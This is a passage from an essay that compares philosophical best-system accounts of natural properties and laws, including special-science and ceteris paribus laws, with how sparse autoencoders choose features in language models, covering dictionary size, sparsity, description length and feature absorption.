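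The measure would also be a bad guide to a language model's features if we treated single neurons as fundamental. A neuron would then have the shortest possible definition, much shorter than that of a direction spread over hundreds of neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues found that latents, whose directions can combine many neurons, were generally easier to interpret.

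### Laws first, then natural properties

Gómez Sánchez proposes that a property is natural if and only if it figures in a law. This seems circular, because Lewis needed natural properties to say what the laws are. She avoids the circle by finding the laws in rounds:

1. Start with a language whose basic words refer only to fundamental properties. A competing system may introduce new predicates, as long as each has a definition in this language. Systems gain from accuracy, strength and simplicity, and simplicity now has two parts, the length of the axioms and the total length of the definitions of their predicates. The axioms of the winning system are the level-1 laws.
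2. Add to the starting language every predicate that appears in a level-1 law, and also the predicate "is a level-1 law". Hold the competition again, but measure definitions in the enlarged language. The winner's axioms are the level-2 laws.
3. Continue without end. Each round adds the predicates from all earlier laws, and a predicate for being one of those laws.

A statement is a law if it is an axiom at any level. A property is natural if a predicate for it appears in one of these laws, so a property that counts as natural in one round helps to set the standard for the next.

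She illustrates this with hunger. Suppose that in humans one type of neuron, AgRP, fires when energy stores are low and strengthens the desire to eat, and that in Martians "AgRQ meurons" do the same. Once one round has produced laws about each, the next round can use a short definition of hunger: a creature is hungry if it has some property that figures in laws of that pattern. The definition refers to the laws, so it doesn't need to list the human and Martian states. "Hungry predators take higher risks while hunting" is then a candidate law that adds little complexity.

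However, "Hungry creatures have low energy stores" does not become a law, because it follows from the definition of hunger and so adds no information. To count as natural, a property therefore has to appear in generalisations beyond those that define it. This condition is demanding, and it would be sensible for features too. If a researcher defines a feature as whatever activates on French text, "it activates on French text" is no evidence that the feature is useful for anything else.

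The scheme also deals with grue. Suppose that all emeralds are green and all sapphires are blue. Call something a "gremerald" if it is an emerald observed before 3000 or a sapphire not observed before then, and a "grapphire" if it is a sapphire observed before 3000 or an emerald not observed before then. "Bleen" is "grue" with the colors swapped. Then "all gremeralds are grue" and "all grapphires are bleen" convey the same information as the ordinary pair of laws in the same number of words. But the definition of grue contains the definitions of green and blue, so the contrived pair counts as more complex and the scheme prefers the ordinary pair.

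### Whether the process starts

Schwarz thinks the idea is nice but doesn't work. Suppose the winner of the first round mentions only fundamental properties, as the laws of physics might. The language already has predicates for those properties, so adding them changes nothing. The second round then has the same winner as the first, and so does every later round. As a result, the language never gains predicates for hunger or any other special-science property.

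As stated, the objection leaves out part of the procedure. After the first round, the language gains the predicate "is a level-1 law" as well as the predicates in those laws. This changes the second round even if the first winner refers only to fundamental properties, because definitions such as "has some property that plays this role in the level-1 laws" become shorter. The first winner may also refer to non-fundamental properties. Gómez Sánchez wants the competition to reward strength so much that the winning system would fill a library, and Schwarz himself says that the laws of physics do not imply most special-science regularities, so adding those regularities would make a system stronger. A winner of that size could well include "water molecule", which has a fairly short definition.

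These points show that the process can move forward, but not that it does, let alone that it reaches hunger. The level-1 laws might contain no role worth naming, and then the new predicate would not change the result. Schwarz's broader complaint is that we don't know what the hierarchy contains, whereas we do know that there are special-science laws. He concludes that the hierarchy is ill-suited to *define* them.

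### All chavens are reck

Schwarz also objects that the wrong properties may be selected. Suppose some round produces the laws "all ravens are black" and "all cherries are red". Call a thing a "chaven" if it is a cherry or a raven, and "reck" if it is a red cherry or a black raven. "All chavens are reck" then implies both original laws, since no raven is a cherry. This replaces two laws with one but adds two fairly short definitions.

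Gómez Sánchez does not seem to have published a reply, and the closest her paper comes to one is the passage on grue. The definition of "reck" contains "red" and "black", just as the definition of "grue" contains "green" and "blue", so the chaven system also has longer definitions than its rival. But the chaven system needs one law fewer than its rival, while the grue system needs just as many. A crude word count illustrates the trade-off. "Raven", "black", "cherry" and "red" are already in the language, so each counts as one word. The definition of "chaven", "cherry or raven", then has three words, and the definition of "reck", "red and cherry or black and raven", has seven.

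| | The two ordinary laws | "All chavens are reck" |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the laws | 8 | 4 |
| Words in the definitions | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

If all words count equally, the ordinary laws are simpler, with a total of 12 against 14 for the laws with chavens. If a word in a law counts twice as much as a word in a definition, the laws with chavens are simpler, with 18 against 20. Her account does not fix this weight, and requires only that the way of balancing the virtues suit the role that laws play in science. One could presumably choose a weight that keeps chavens out. Schwarz grants that such fine-tuning might work here, but he is fairly sure that no setting will work for every case of this type. Once "chaven" is in a law, it also joins the language for all later rounds, where it counts as one word and makes it possible to define other contrived properties in fewer words.

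His other examples are less clear-cut. One is a world with three fundamental quantities whose equations become simpler if one replaces two of the quantities with their product. That isn't obviously a mistake, since physicists don't regard Newtonian momentum as gerrymandered even though it is the product of mass and velocity. Another is a statistical regularity that becomes easier to state if one reclassifies the outliers. That can be cheating, but it can also be how scientists discover that they had treated two diseases as one. A shorter summary can come from a real discovery or from a trick with words, and the length of the summary and its definitions may not be enough to tell which.

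## How sparsity and dictionary size choose the features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face much the same trade-off between simplicity and strength as Lewis's systems. For an SAE, simplicity means few active latents and strength means accurate reconstruction. But Lewis restricted the basic vocabulary before comparing systems, whereas SAE training chooses the dictionary and the descriptions together, so it can shorten the descriptions by changing the dictionary.

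If the dictionary could be any size, an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation in the data. It would need only one active latent per input and would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would list the activations without explaining them. Researchers avoid this by limiting the dictionary's size, and the limit they choose affects which features they find.

### Blue squares

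Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Suppose that every input has one colour and one shape, and that the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. Two dictionaries can then rebuild every activation perfectly:

- Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. Every input activates two of them.
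- Nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Every input activates one of them.

Neither dictionary makes any errors, so they differ only in sparsity. The nine combined latents are sparser, with an L0 of 1 rather than 2. The penalty in ReLU SAEs, which adds up the entries of f, is also lower for the combined latents. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, their sum has length √2, so the "blue square" latent needs an entry of about 1.41, while the separate latents need two entries that add up to 2.

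If inputs come in three colours and three shapes, a researcher who allows only six latents will get one for each colour and each shape, while a researcher who allows nine will get, from the same network, one for each combination. The difference in dictionary size grows with the number of properties. If the inputs also came in three sizes, the choice would be between nine separate latents with three active at a time and 27 combined latents with one active.

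We assumed that this network stores colour and shape separately, so "blue square" is not one of its own directions, but the label still accurately describes the inputs that activate that latent. The disadvantage of combined latents is that they don't cover new combinations of colour and shape. If the training data contained no blue squares, an SAE with combined latents would have no latent for the first one it received, while an SAE with separate latents for "blue" and "square" could still reconstruct it.

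### Counting bits

Another measure of simplicity is the number of bits it takes to tell someone which latents are active. Picking out one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. The result depends on what the sender and receiver already know:

| What they know | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Only how many latents are active | 2 log₂ 6 = 5.17 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |
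| Also that each input has one colour and one shape | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |

The code in the first row wastes bits on messages that nobody will send, such as "blue, red", and on having two messages, "blue, square" and "square, blue", for the same input. Without this waste, the two dictionaries need the same number of bits. But the receiver also needs a copy of the dictionary, and six directions take fewer bits to send than nine, so the smaller dictionary takes fewer bits overall. As with the chavens, the ranking depends on how one counts, even though the network is the same.

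The tie also depends on colour and shape being independent. Suppose that each colour and each shape still occurs a third of the time, but 80% of blue things are squares, 80% of red things are circles and 80% of green things are triangles. The other two shapes are equally common within each colour. An efficient code gives common items short names. Naming the colour and the shape separately still takes 3.17 bits, because the colours are equally common and so are the shapes. Naming the combination takes only 2.51 bits on average, because common combinations such as "blue square" get short names.

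The combined latents therefore save 0.66 bits on every input, while the three extra directions need to be encoded only once. In GPT-2 Small, each direction has 768 numbers, so at 7 bits per number, three directions take 16,128 bits. The combined latents save that many bits after about 24,000 inputs. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens, so by this count even a weak correlation would favour combined latents.

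Six latents can match the 2.51 bits if the sender names the colour first and then uses a separate list of short names for each colour's shapes. But then nobody can decode the shape without knowing the colour. The researcher decides whether to allow such a code, and that choice determines which dictionary is judged better.

### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning units that are unique, complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). In their eight GPT-2 SAEs, the average squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary (768 latents) to 1.14 for the largest (98,304).

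To see where the improvement came from, they developed *stitching*, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the latent in the smaller SAE whose decoder direction is most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. If the highest similarity is below 0.7, call the latent *novel* and add it to the smaller SAE.
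3. Otherwise, call it a *reconstruction latent*. Adding it would represent the same information twice, so swap it for the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the smallest SAE, and adding them all to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. Novel latents are evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. Error was still falling at the largest size, 98,304 latents, so there is no sign that even this many were enough.

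Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". To test whether such latents are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their large dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

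Researchers gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own label from five options. Across 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE made the meta-SAE perform only slightly worse.

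These results make it unlikely that the latents of large SAEs are atomic, but they are weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the real units. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. Presumably something in the remainder distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Later layers of GPT-2 may also respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, even if it can be decomposed. And the meta-SAE has its own dictionary size and sparsity level, so other settings might well have produced different meta-latents.

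Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective, so they advise fitting it to the task, though different tasks may not favour different sizes. Combined latents are better evidence than novel latents that the right features depend on the task, because a dictionary with "blue square" and one with "blue" and "square" can carry the same information. Novel latents do not support that view, since an SAE with no latent for "make sure" lacks it for every user.

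The paper acknowledges that it covers only two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and no very large SAEs. Its methods do not find canonical units or determine which dictionary size to use for a given task, and the authors are unsure whether canonical units exist. They also chose the similarity thresholds by judgement after looking at the data, using 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

### The case for atoms

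Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that Leask and colleagues doubt. They start from the assumption that every activation is a sum of directions from a fixed list of M "atoms", with at most K of them active at a time. If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and no small group of directions is close to redundant, they prove that any other dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly is worse in a definite sense:

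- It cannot make do with fewer than K active latents on every input.
- If it has fewer than M latents, some input must activate at least 2K of them.
- If it has M latents and never needs more than K, it is the same dictionary.

The theorem is consistent with the example of the blue squares, in which the atoms are three colours and three shapes (K = 2) and a rival dictionary needs only one active latent, because the inputs in that example are not varied enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem requires inputs with every combination of K atoms, including red with blue, and it requires the strengths of the atoms to vary freely. In the example, blue and square always have the same strength, so a single direction can represent both. If some inputs were strongly square but only faintly blue, a "blue square" latent would get the proportions wrong. How far the theorem applies to language models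 therefore depends on how freely their features vary. SAEs also tolerate some error, so they can use combined latents that get the proportions slightly wrong.

The theory also predicts that SAEs too small to hold all the atoms will, at the right level of sparsity, find the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and found that about 70% of the latents at a size of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. They also looked at hierarchies such as places and species, where the usual account of feature splitting predicts that narrow latents replace broad ones. Some broad latents did disappear as the dictionary grew, but they returned when it grew further, and at every level of the hierarchies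 the SAEs did best at one of the two largest sizes.

This is good evidence that many latents are not artefacts of one dictionary size. It is less clear that the persistent latents are atoms of the model, because regularities in the training texts could also make latents recur. Peng and colleagues partly address this by training on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections, which is far more than chance would produce but leaves many unmatched.

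If the theory is right, dictionary size determines only how far down a fixed list of atoms the SAE gets, not which vocabulary it uses. But this holds only if the researcher also sets the sparsity correctly, since the theorem about small dictionaries assumes that the SAE has the same K as the atoms. Nobody knows this number for a real model. Simulations suggest that a somewhat wrong value does little harm, but without an independent estimate of K, a defender of atoms could always blame unwanted splitting on the wrong sparsity. Under the theory, the researcher's choice of vocabulary therefore depends on sparsity instead of dictionary size, and sparsity would at least have a correct value.

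### Description length instead of sparsity

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to replace sparsity with the number of bits. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who accepts a small error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, says which latents are active and how strongly. If L0 of the D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one activation takes at most about

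L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Reducing L0 makes the message shorter, but it usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the error the same, which makes each latent's name longer. The best SAE is therefore sparse but not as sparse as possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing an activation of GPT-2, with B = 7:

| Description | Active items | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The 768 numbers themselves | 768 | 5,376 |
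| An SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 2,000 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplied by B where the formula adds B, but the ordinary SAE has the shortest message either way. The comparison slightly favours this SAE, because it loses 7% of the variance and the other two descriptions lose none. So description length rules out the SAE equivalent of "everything is F", which sparsity alone would rank first.

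They also trained SAEs on pictures of handwritten digits and compared settings that gave the same error. The sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The settings with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, which many digits share.

Description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can split them into three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always lowers L0, because an input with both features then activates one latent instead of two. It does not always save bits:

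| | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (both on 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A and B correlated (both on 5% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

By this measure, a latent for "both" is justified only if the two features occur together often enough, which fits the intuition that a common combination should have its own word.

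The measure still favours combined latents such as "blue square". Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the bits for each latent separately. With independent colours and shapes, this gives 5.51 bits for the six separate latents and 4.53 for the nine combined ones. Counting separately ignores that a blue thing cannot also be red, which adds more unnecessary bits to the total for the six latents. The nine latents need three extra directions in the decoder, but the decoder is only counted once, so its bits become negligible over a large dataset.

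The reason for counting each latent separately is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they need to understand each latent without checking what all the others are doing. This is reasonable, but it is a requirement of the explanation's readers rather than a fact about the network. The researcher also has to decide how much error to accept and how precisely to record each strength. The data then determine the best dictionary size, so using description length replaces one arbitrary-looking choice with several that are easier to debate.

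### Which kind of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that description length improves on sparsity because it discourages pointless feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose dictionary size, and makes the explanation unique. They treat replacing sparsity with description length as a change from one kind of simplicity to another. *Parsimony* is the number of entities an explanation mentions, *conciseness* is its length in bits given some background theory, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

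None of the three criteria settles the colour and shape example by itself. Parsimony depends on which entities count, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge is often unclear. The combined dictionary uses one latent per input instead of two, but it contains nine latents in total instead of six. Conciseness depends on the background theory, such as whether the sender and receiver know that each input has one colour. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and in a small example the choice of language can easily affect the length more than the choice of dictionary does.

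Besides simplicity, their framework uses other signs that an explanation is true, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. These include *fruitfulness*, which is success on data not used to make the explanation, and being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change would improve the balance of accuracy and complexity. Fruitfulness distinguishes the two dictionaries if the training data contains no blue squares, because only the separate latents can reconstruct them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think SAE explanations do poorly on being hard to vary, since researchers often enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without a clear justification.

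The framework improves on sparsity by also using evidence from the network. But the virtues it uses to judge explanations can conflict, as accuracy and simplicity do, and it has no formula for weighing them. According to the paper that proposes it, finding a suitable measure of simplicity for interpretability is also still an open problem, as Lewis thought it was for laws of nature.

### Latents with exceptions

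Sparsity can also make a latent that looks sensible fail to activate on some relevant texts. A text about algebra is also about mathematics, so it should activate both a "mathematics" latent and an "algebra" latent. But an SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the mathematics direction to the "algebra" latent's direction and leaving the "mathematics" latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "mathematics" latent then means something like "mathematics other than algebra". Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the latent would still label it "mathematics" and might never notice the exception.

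*A is for Absorption* (2024) tests for such problems using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. One test predicts the letter from the single best latent, and then from the best two. For the letter L, two latents did much better than one, a sign that the feature had split, while for N the second latent added little. In SAEs for Gemma 2, absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. This test gives an objective reason to prefer some SAEs to others, but only for properties that researchers have already chosen to look for.

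Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption during training. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, the researcher picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and training requires the SAE to rebuild each activation from its first m₁ latents alone, then from its first m₂, and so on. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents, in the notation used here, as

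x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = D₁…ₘᵢ f₁…ₘᵢ + c,

where the subscripts mean that only the first mᵢ directions and entries count. If "mathematics" is among the early latents and "algebra" is not, the "mathematics" latent has to be active on algebra too, because the early latents have to manage without "algebra". The method thus encourages broad latents to come first and specialised ones later.

A single SAE now contains both a coarse dictionary and a fine one, so the researcher no longer has to choose between them, but still has to choose the nested sizes. In the colour and shape example, a first group of six latents would probably learn colours and shapes, while a first group of nine could learn "blue square" again. Some versions draw the sizes at random during training, from a distribution the researcher chooses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not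 guarantee the same latents at different levels of sparsity or in different training runs.

Absorption is one reason a latent may fail to activate on inputs that it seems to be about. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure such failures, whatever their cause, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model passages that activate a latent and ask it to write ten similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that also activate it. The method does not use a label for the latent, so a bad label cannot distort the result.

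Of 1,347 latents with good interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages written by a language model. To check whether bad writing explained the failures, people compared passages with the originals without knowing which ones had activated the latent. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate it "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that had activated it.

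Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million. It also fell as size increased among smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. These averages exclude rare latents and latents that depend on long passages. Together, the excluded latents made up 79% of the sample at the largest size, so the averages may not hold for most latents in a very wide dictionary.

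Low sensitivity is a drawback of large dictionaries, but an insensitive latent is not always defective. The third base64 latent, which responds to strings that encode ordinary text, would have seemed insensitive to anyone who had not noticed what those strings had in common. Tian and colleagues rely on language models and people to judge similarity, and a latent may respond to a finer distinction than they can see. Sensitivity also does not identify a best dictionary size, because the smaller SAEs that do well on it usually reconstruct the activations less accurately, and the researcher still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

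### Deciding on the concepts first

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have accumulated measures of SAE quality without saying what a good dictionary should be. In their ideal dictionary, each latent stands for exactly one concept and each concept has exactly one latent. They add that only a few latents should be active at a time, since nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

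On this view, the right dictionary size is the number of concepts. An SAE with fewer latents has to leave concepts out or mix them together, and one with more has unused or duplicate latents. But somebody has to decide what the concepts are. If they are three colours and three shapes, the right size is six and a latent for "blue square" is a mistake. If they are the nine combinations, the right size is nine. Zhang and Wang accept this, and say that the set of concepts must be "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity" before one can judge whether a latent stands for exactly one of them. The researcher still chooses the concepts, but has to do so openly and in advance.

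Their experiments also raise doubts about what sparsity achieves. Across more than 600 SAEs, they tested whether a language model could use a latent's label to rank three passages by how strongly each one activated the latent. For the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation, the model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest (guessing would give about 17%). The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what it should be, since the latents that matter most to an SAE's description should be the clearest. These latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates among the decoder directions.

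Some duplicates come from what Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. An SAE might learn several latents for colour instead of one, each adding the same colour direction in a different context. Only one is active at a time, so the SAE looks sparse and has no unused latents, but the extra latents represent no new concepts. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". The two were active 316 and 57 times but coincided only 7 times, which makes them look like different features. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations had very similar effects on the model's output.

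Experiments like this can help separate useful splits from useless ones. The latents for letters and digits in base64 also split a broader latent, but they support different predictions about the next character. Merging them loses a distinction that affects the model's output, whereas merging the latents for "the" and "whose" would apparently lose much less.

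## Laws relative to the vocabulary of a science

Whether a dictionary of colours and shapes is better than a dictionary of combinations depends on how one counts, and no way of counting seems compulsory. The best system account of laws has the same difficulty. Lewis dealt with it by allowing only natural properties, and Gómez Sánchez tries to recover the natural properties from the laws. In *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, Callender and Cohen (2010) defend the "better best system" account, which they first proposed in 2009. They give up the search for one correct vocabulary and let each vocabulary have its own laws.

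### From one vocabulary to many

The first premise is that we can compare the simplicity of two systems only if they share a vocabulary, as "grue" and "everything is F" have already illustrated. No neutral language exists in which to measure both. Callender and Cohen say that strength is also relative, because what follows from some axioms depends on which words are available. This is less convincing, since the number of possible worlds a system rules out doesn't depend on its wording. But the argument doesn't need strength to be relative, because if simplicity has no neutral measure, neither does the balance between simplicity and strength.

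Natural properties would provide a shared vocabulary, but the second premise is that we have no independent way to find out which properties are natural. Two worlds could contain exactly the same events, and "all Fs are Gs" could belong to the simplest and strongest system anyone could write for either, even though F and G are perfectly natural in only one of them. On Lewis's account the generalisation is a law only in that world, yet a scientist who had seen all of history and could do any calculation could not tell which world she was in. Physicists choose properties and laws together. Murray Gell-Mann posited particles with fractional charges partly because they made a simple and powerful theory possible, and he had no separate test for whether fractional charge is natural.

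A defender of natural properties can reply that scientists might use the best possible methods and still be wrong. That seems right, and this possibility does not show that there are no natural properties. But it makes them awkward for a best system account, because one attraction of treating laws as summaries of events was that anyone who knew all the events could work out the laws.

The third premise is that the special sciences have laws. Callender and Cohen use Malthus's law from ecology, which describes a population that grows unchecked:

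P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ

Here P₀ is the initial population, r is the growth rate and t is the time. A population of 100 rabbits with a growth rate of 0.5 per year will grow to about 272 in two years. Ecologists use the law to predict populations and work out what would have happened with more rabbits at the start. Like Newton's first law, it describes default behavior, and further laws explain departures from that default. But "rabbit", like "hunger", does not name a fundamental property, so Lewis's restriction excludes the law from the best system.

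One could still fix a single vocabulary by agreement, such as a list of observable quantities. Any such list would be somewhat arbitrary, and it might exclude theories that turn out to be true. Physicists who had agreed to describe everything by positions and velocities in ordinary three-dimensional space would have ruled out relativity before testing it. A single list would also leave some sciences without laws. Callender and Cohen therefore allow any choice of basic kinds, which are the properties and sorts of thing that a system's basic words stand for. Their definition is, in effect:

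*A true generalisation is a law relative to the basic kinds K if and only if it is in every system that is best relative to K.*

Competing systems all use the same basic words, so nobody has to compare simplicity across vocabularies. K might contain mass, charge and spin, or predators, prey and birth rates. *Natural laws are descriptions not rules* uses the example of an economist who wants systems about prices and demand rather than quarks. The best of those systems gives the laws of economics. Each science also applies its own standards of simplicity, strength and balance, so systems in ecology need not meet the standards of physics. In *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System*, Demarest and Wilhelm (2026) still list relativising laws to a vocabulary among the main variants of Lewis's account.

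### Why particles would obey a law of ecology

Rabbits consist of particles, and the arrangement of those particles fixes every fact about the rabbits. The particles move according to the laws of physics, which are not stated in terms of rabbits. Yet rabbit populations grow according to Malthus's law, and ecologists expect the next population to do the same. Philosophers call this the conspiracy problem, because the particles' movements can look coordinated to make the laws of ecology hold.

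The laws of physics alone cannot explain why Malthus's law holds, because they are compatible with countless starting arrangements of particles, including many that would never produce a rabbit. Malthus's law therefore also depends on how the universe began. Scientists can rely on the laws of physics in new cases, but the starting arrangement seems to be just one particular fact, so it is puzzling that a generalisation that depends on it is so reliable.

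The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer answer by adding two statements to the fundamental laws. The first is that the early universe had very low entropy (roughly, very little disorder). The second is that probability is spread evenly over all the exact arrangements of particles compatible with that. Almost all of these arrangements lead to a world in which ice melts in warm water and gas spreads through a room, so such behaviour is overwhelmingly probable. Albert and Loewer hold that the same probabilities cover everything else, from the growth of rabbit populations to the fact that people keep spatulas in kitchens. If they are right, particles in a universe like ours were always likely to behave this way.

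Callender and Cohen accept this for heat but doubt that it extends to rabbits. A probability distribution is defined over a space of possible states. For n particles, the physicist's space has 6n dimensions, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. An ecologist's space might have one dimension for the number of one-year-old females and another for the number of two-year-olds. A history that is typical in one space may be atypical in the other, and nobody knows whether Malthus's law is probable in the physicist's space.

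They also object that Albert and Loewer's account allows laws of ecology to be disqualified on the basis of physics. If Malthus's law had a low probability according to physics, it would be just a coincidence, however useful it was to ecologists.

A defender of Albert and Loewer can answer that the special sciences are connected, rather than thousands of separate coincidences. How a rabbit moves depends on its muscles, which depend on signals from nerves, which depend on the movement of ions. If physics makes the behaviour of ions probable, it also makes the behaviour of muscles more probable. This makes their claim more plausible, but the calculation is still missing.

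Callender and Cohen try to show that the conspiracy problem is not a real problem. A coincidence is improbable only relative to some probability distribution, and the best system for physics may not contain one for the start of the universe, in which case the starting arrangement is a brute fact, like the speed of light. If physics does contain one, it will probably disagree with the probabilities that ecologists use, and then each science has a puzzle about the other. Physicists may wonder why particles follow the patterns of rabbit reproduction, and ecologists, whose vocabulary does not include gravity, may wonder why rabbits fall down rather than up. Callender and Cohen conclude that if every best system has such a puzzle, it is not a problem for any of them.

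This explains how Malthus's law can be a law without its status depending on physics, but it doesn't explain why the law is true. Callender and Cohen also accept that rabbits depend on particles and not the other way round, so the relation between ecology and physics is less symmetrical than the argument implies.

The mathematics of the law suggests a more satisfying answer. Suppose that births minus deaths come to r per rabbit per year. The population then grows at the rate

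dP/dt = rP,

and the only solution that starts from P₀ is P₀eʳᵗ. Anything that copies itself at a constant rate per head will obey Malthus's law, whether it is a rabbit or a bacterium. The particles in different rabbits don't need to coordinate with each other, as long as each rabbit survives and breeds at the usual rate. Explaining why there are rabbits at all is a job for physiology and evolution, and that explanation does eventually reach back to the early universe, as Albert and Loewer say. They and their critics are partly answering different questions, because what makes a generalisation a law may not be what makes it true.

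### Laws with exceptions

Real populations run out of food and catch diseases, so few obey Malthus's law exactly. This is a problem for a definition that counts only true generalisations as laws. Scientists usually add that a law holds *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Callender and Cohen leave it to others to say what this means.

Schrenk (2014), in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, has a proposal. He arrived independently at a similar account of laws, with a separate competition for each science, and he lets the competing systems list their exceptions. "Tigers have black and orange stripes, other things being equal" is then short for:

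*For every u, if u is a tiger, and u is not a₁ or a₂ or … or aₙ, then u has black and orange stripes.*

The list consists of the individual tigers without such stripes, such as albinos. Each exception makes the system longer, so a generalisation may be included if it has a few exceptions but probably not if it has a great many. No biologist could write out the whole list, but Schrenk imagines an omniscient helper who can, and says that a biologist who adds "other things being equal" is trusting that the sentence, once completed with the list, belongs to the best system for biology.

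In *Better Best Systems*, Backmann and Reutlinger agree that the list avoids a dilemma posed by the philosopher Marc Lange. Without a qualification, the law about tigers is false. If the qualification only means "unless something interferes", the law seems to amount to the trivial claim that tigers have stripes except when they don't. But Backmann and Reutlinger object that a list does not explain why a tiger is an exception or specify what conditions produce exceptions.

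Schrenk has a partial reply, since he intends the lists only for exceptions that scientists cannot describe in general terms. Albino tigers are therefore a poor example, because a clause about albinism would cover them all. Other exceptions may have no such general description, and a list is appropriate for those.

General clauses cause a different problem because they often need terms from another science. According to the law of demand, the price of a good rises when demand for it rises and supply stays the same. A natural disaster that cuts buyers off from sellers can prevent this, but "natural disaster" isn't a term of economics. Backmann and Reutlinger argue that the vocabulary of economics would have to include physical terms. The laws of economics would then risk the redundancy that the account was supposed to avoid, because they would share a system with physical laws that already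 cover the same events.

The threat seems real only if economists import the whole of fundamental physics. Adding the word "earthquake" to economics doesn't let anyone derive prices from the motion of particles. Sciences also often borrow words from each other. Schrenk mentions the medical law that people cannot survive much longer than ten days without water, which needs a term from chemistry. A drawback of this reply is that "the vocabulary of economics" has no sharp boundary, and different boundaries may give slightly different laws.

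Idealised laws are harder to accommodate. Economists often state the law of demand for markets with perfect competition, where, among other things, every buyer and seller has complete information. No real market is like that, so the law is either false of real markets or true only because it applies to nothing, in which case it adds no strength to a system. Backmann and Reutlinger conclude that the account leaves out much of what scientists call laws.

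The best repair is probably to relax the requirement that laws be true. David Braddon-Mitchell suggested in 2001 that a system may contain slightly false laws if they make it much simpler, and Gómez Sánchez also lets systems give up some accuracy. Somebody then has to decide how much error is acceptable, as researchers do when they train an SAE.

### Strange vocabularies and the charge of convention

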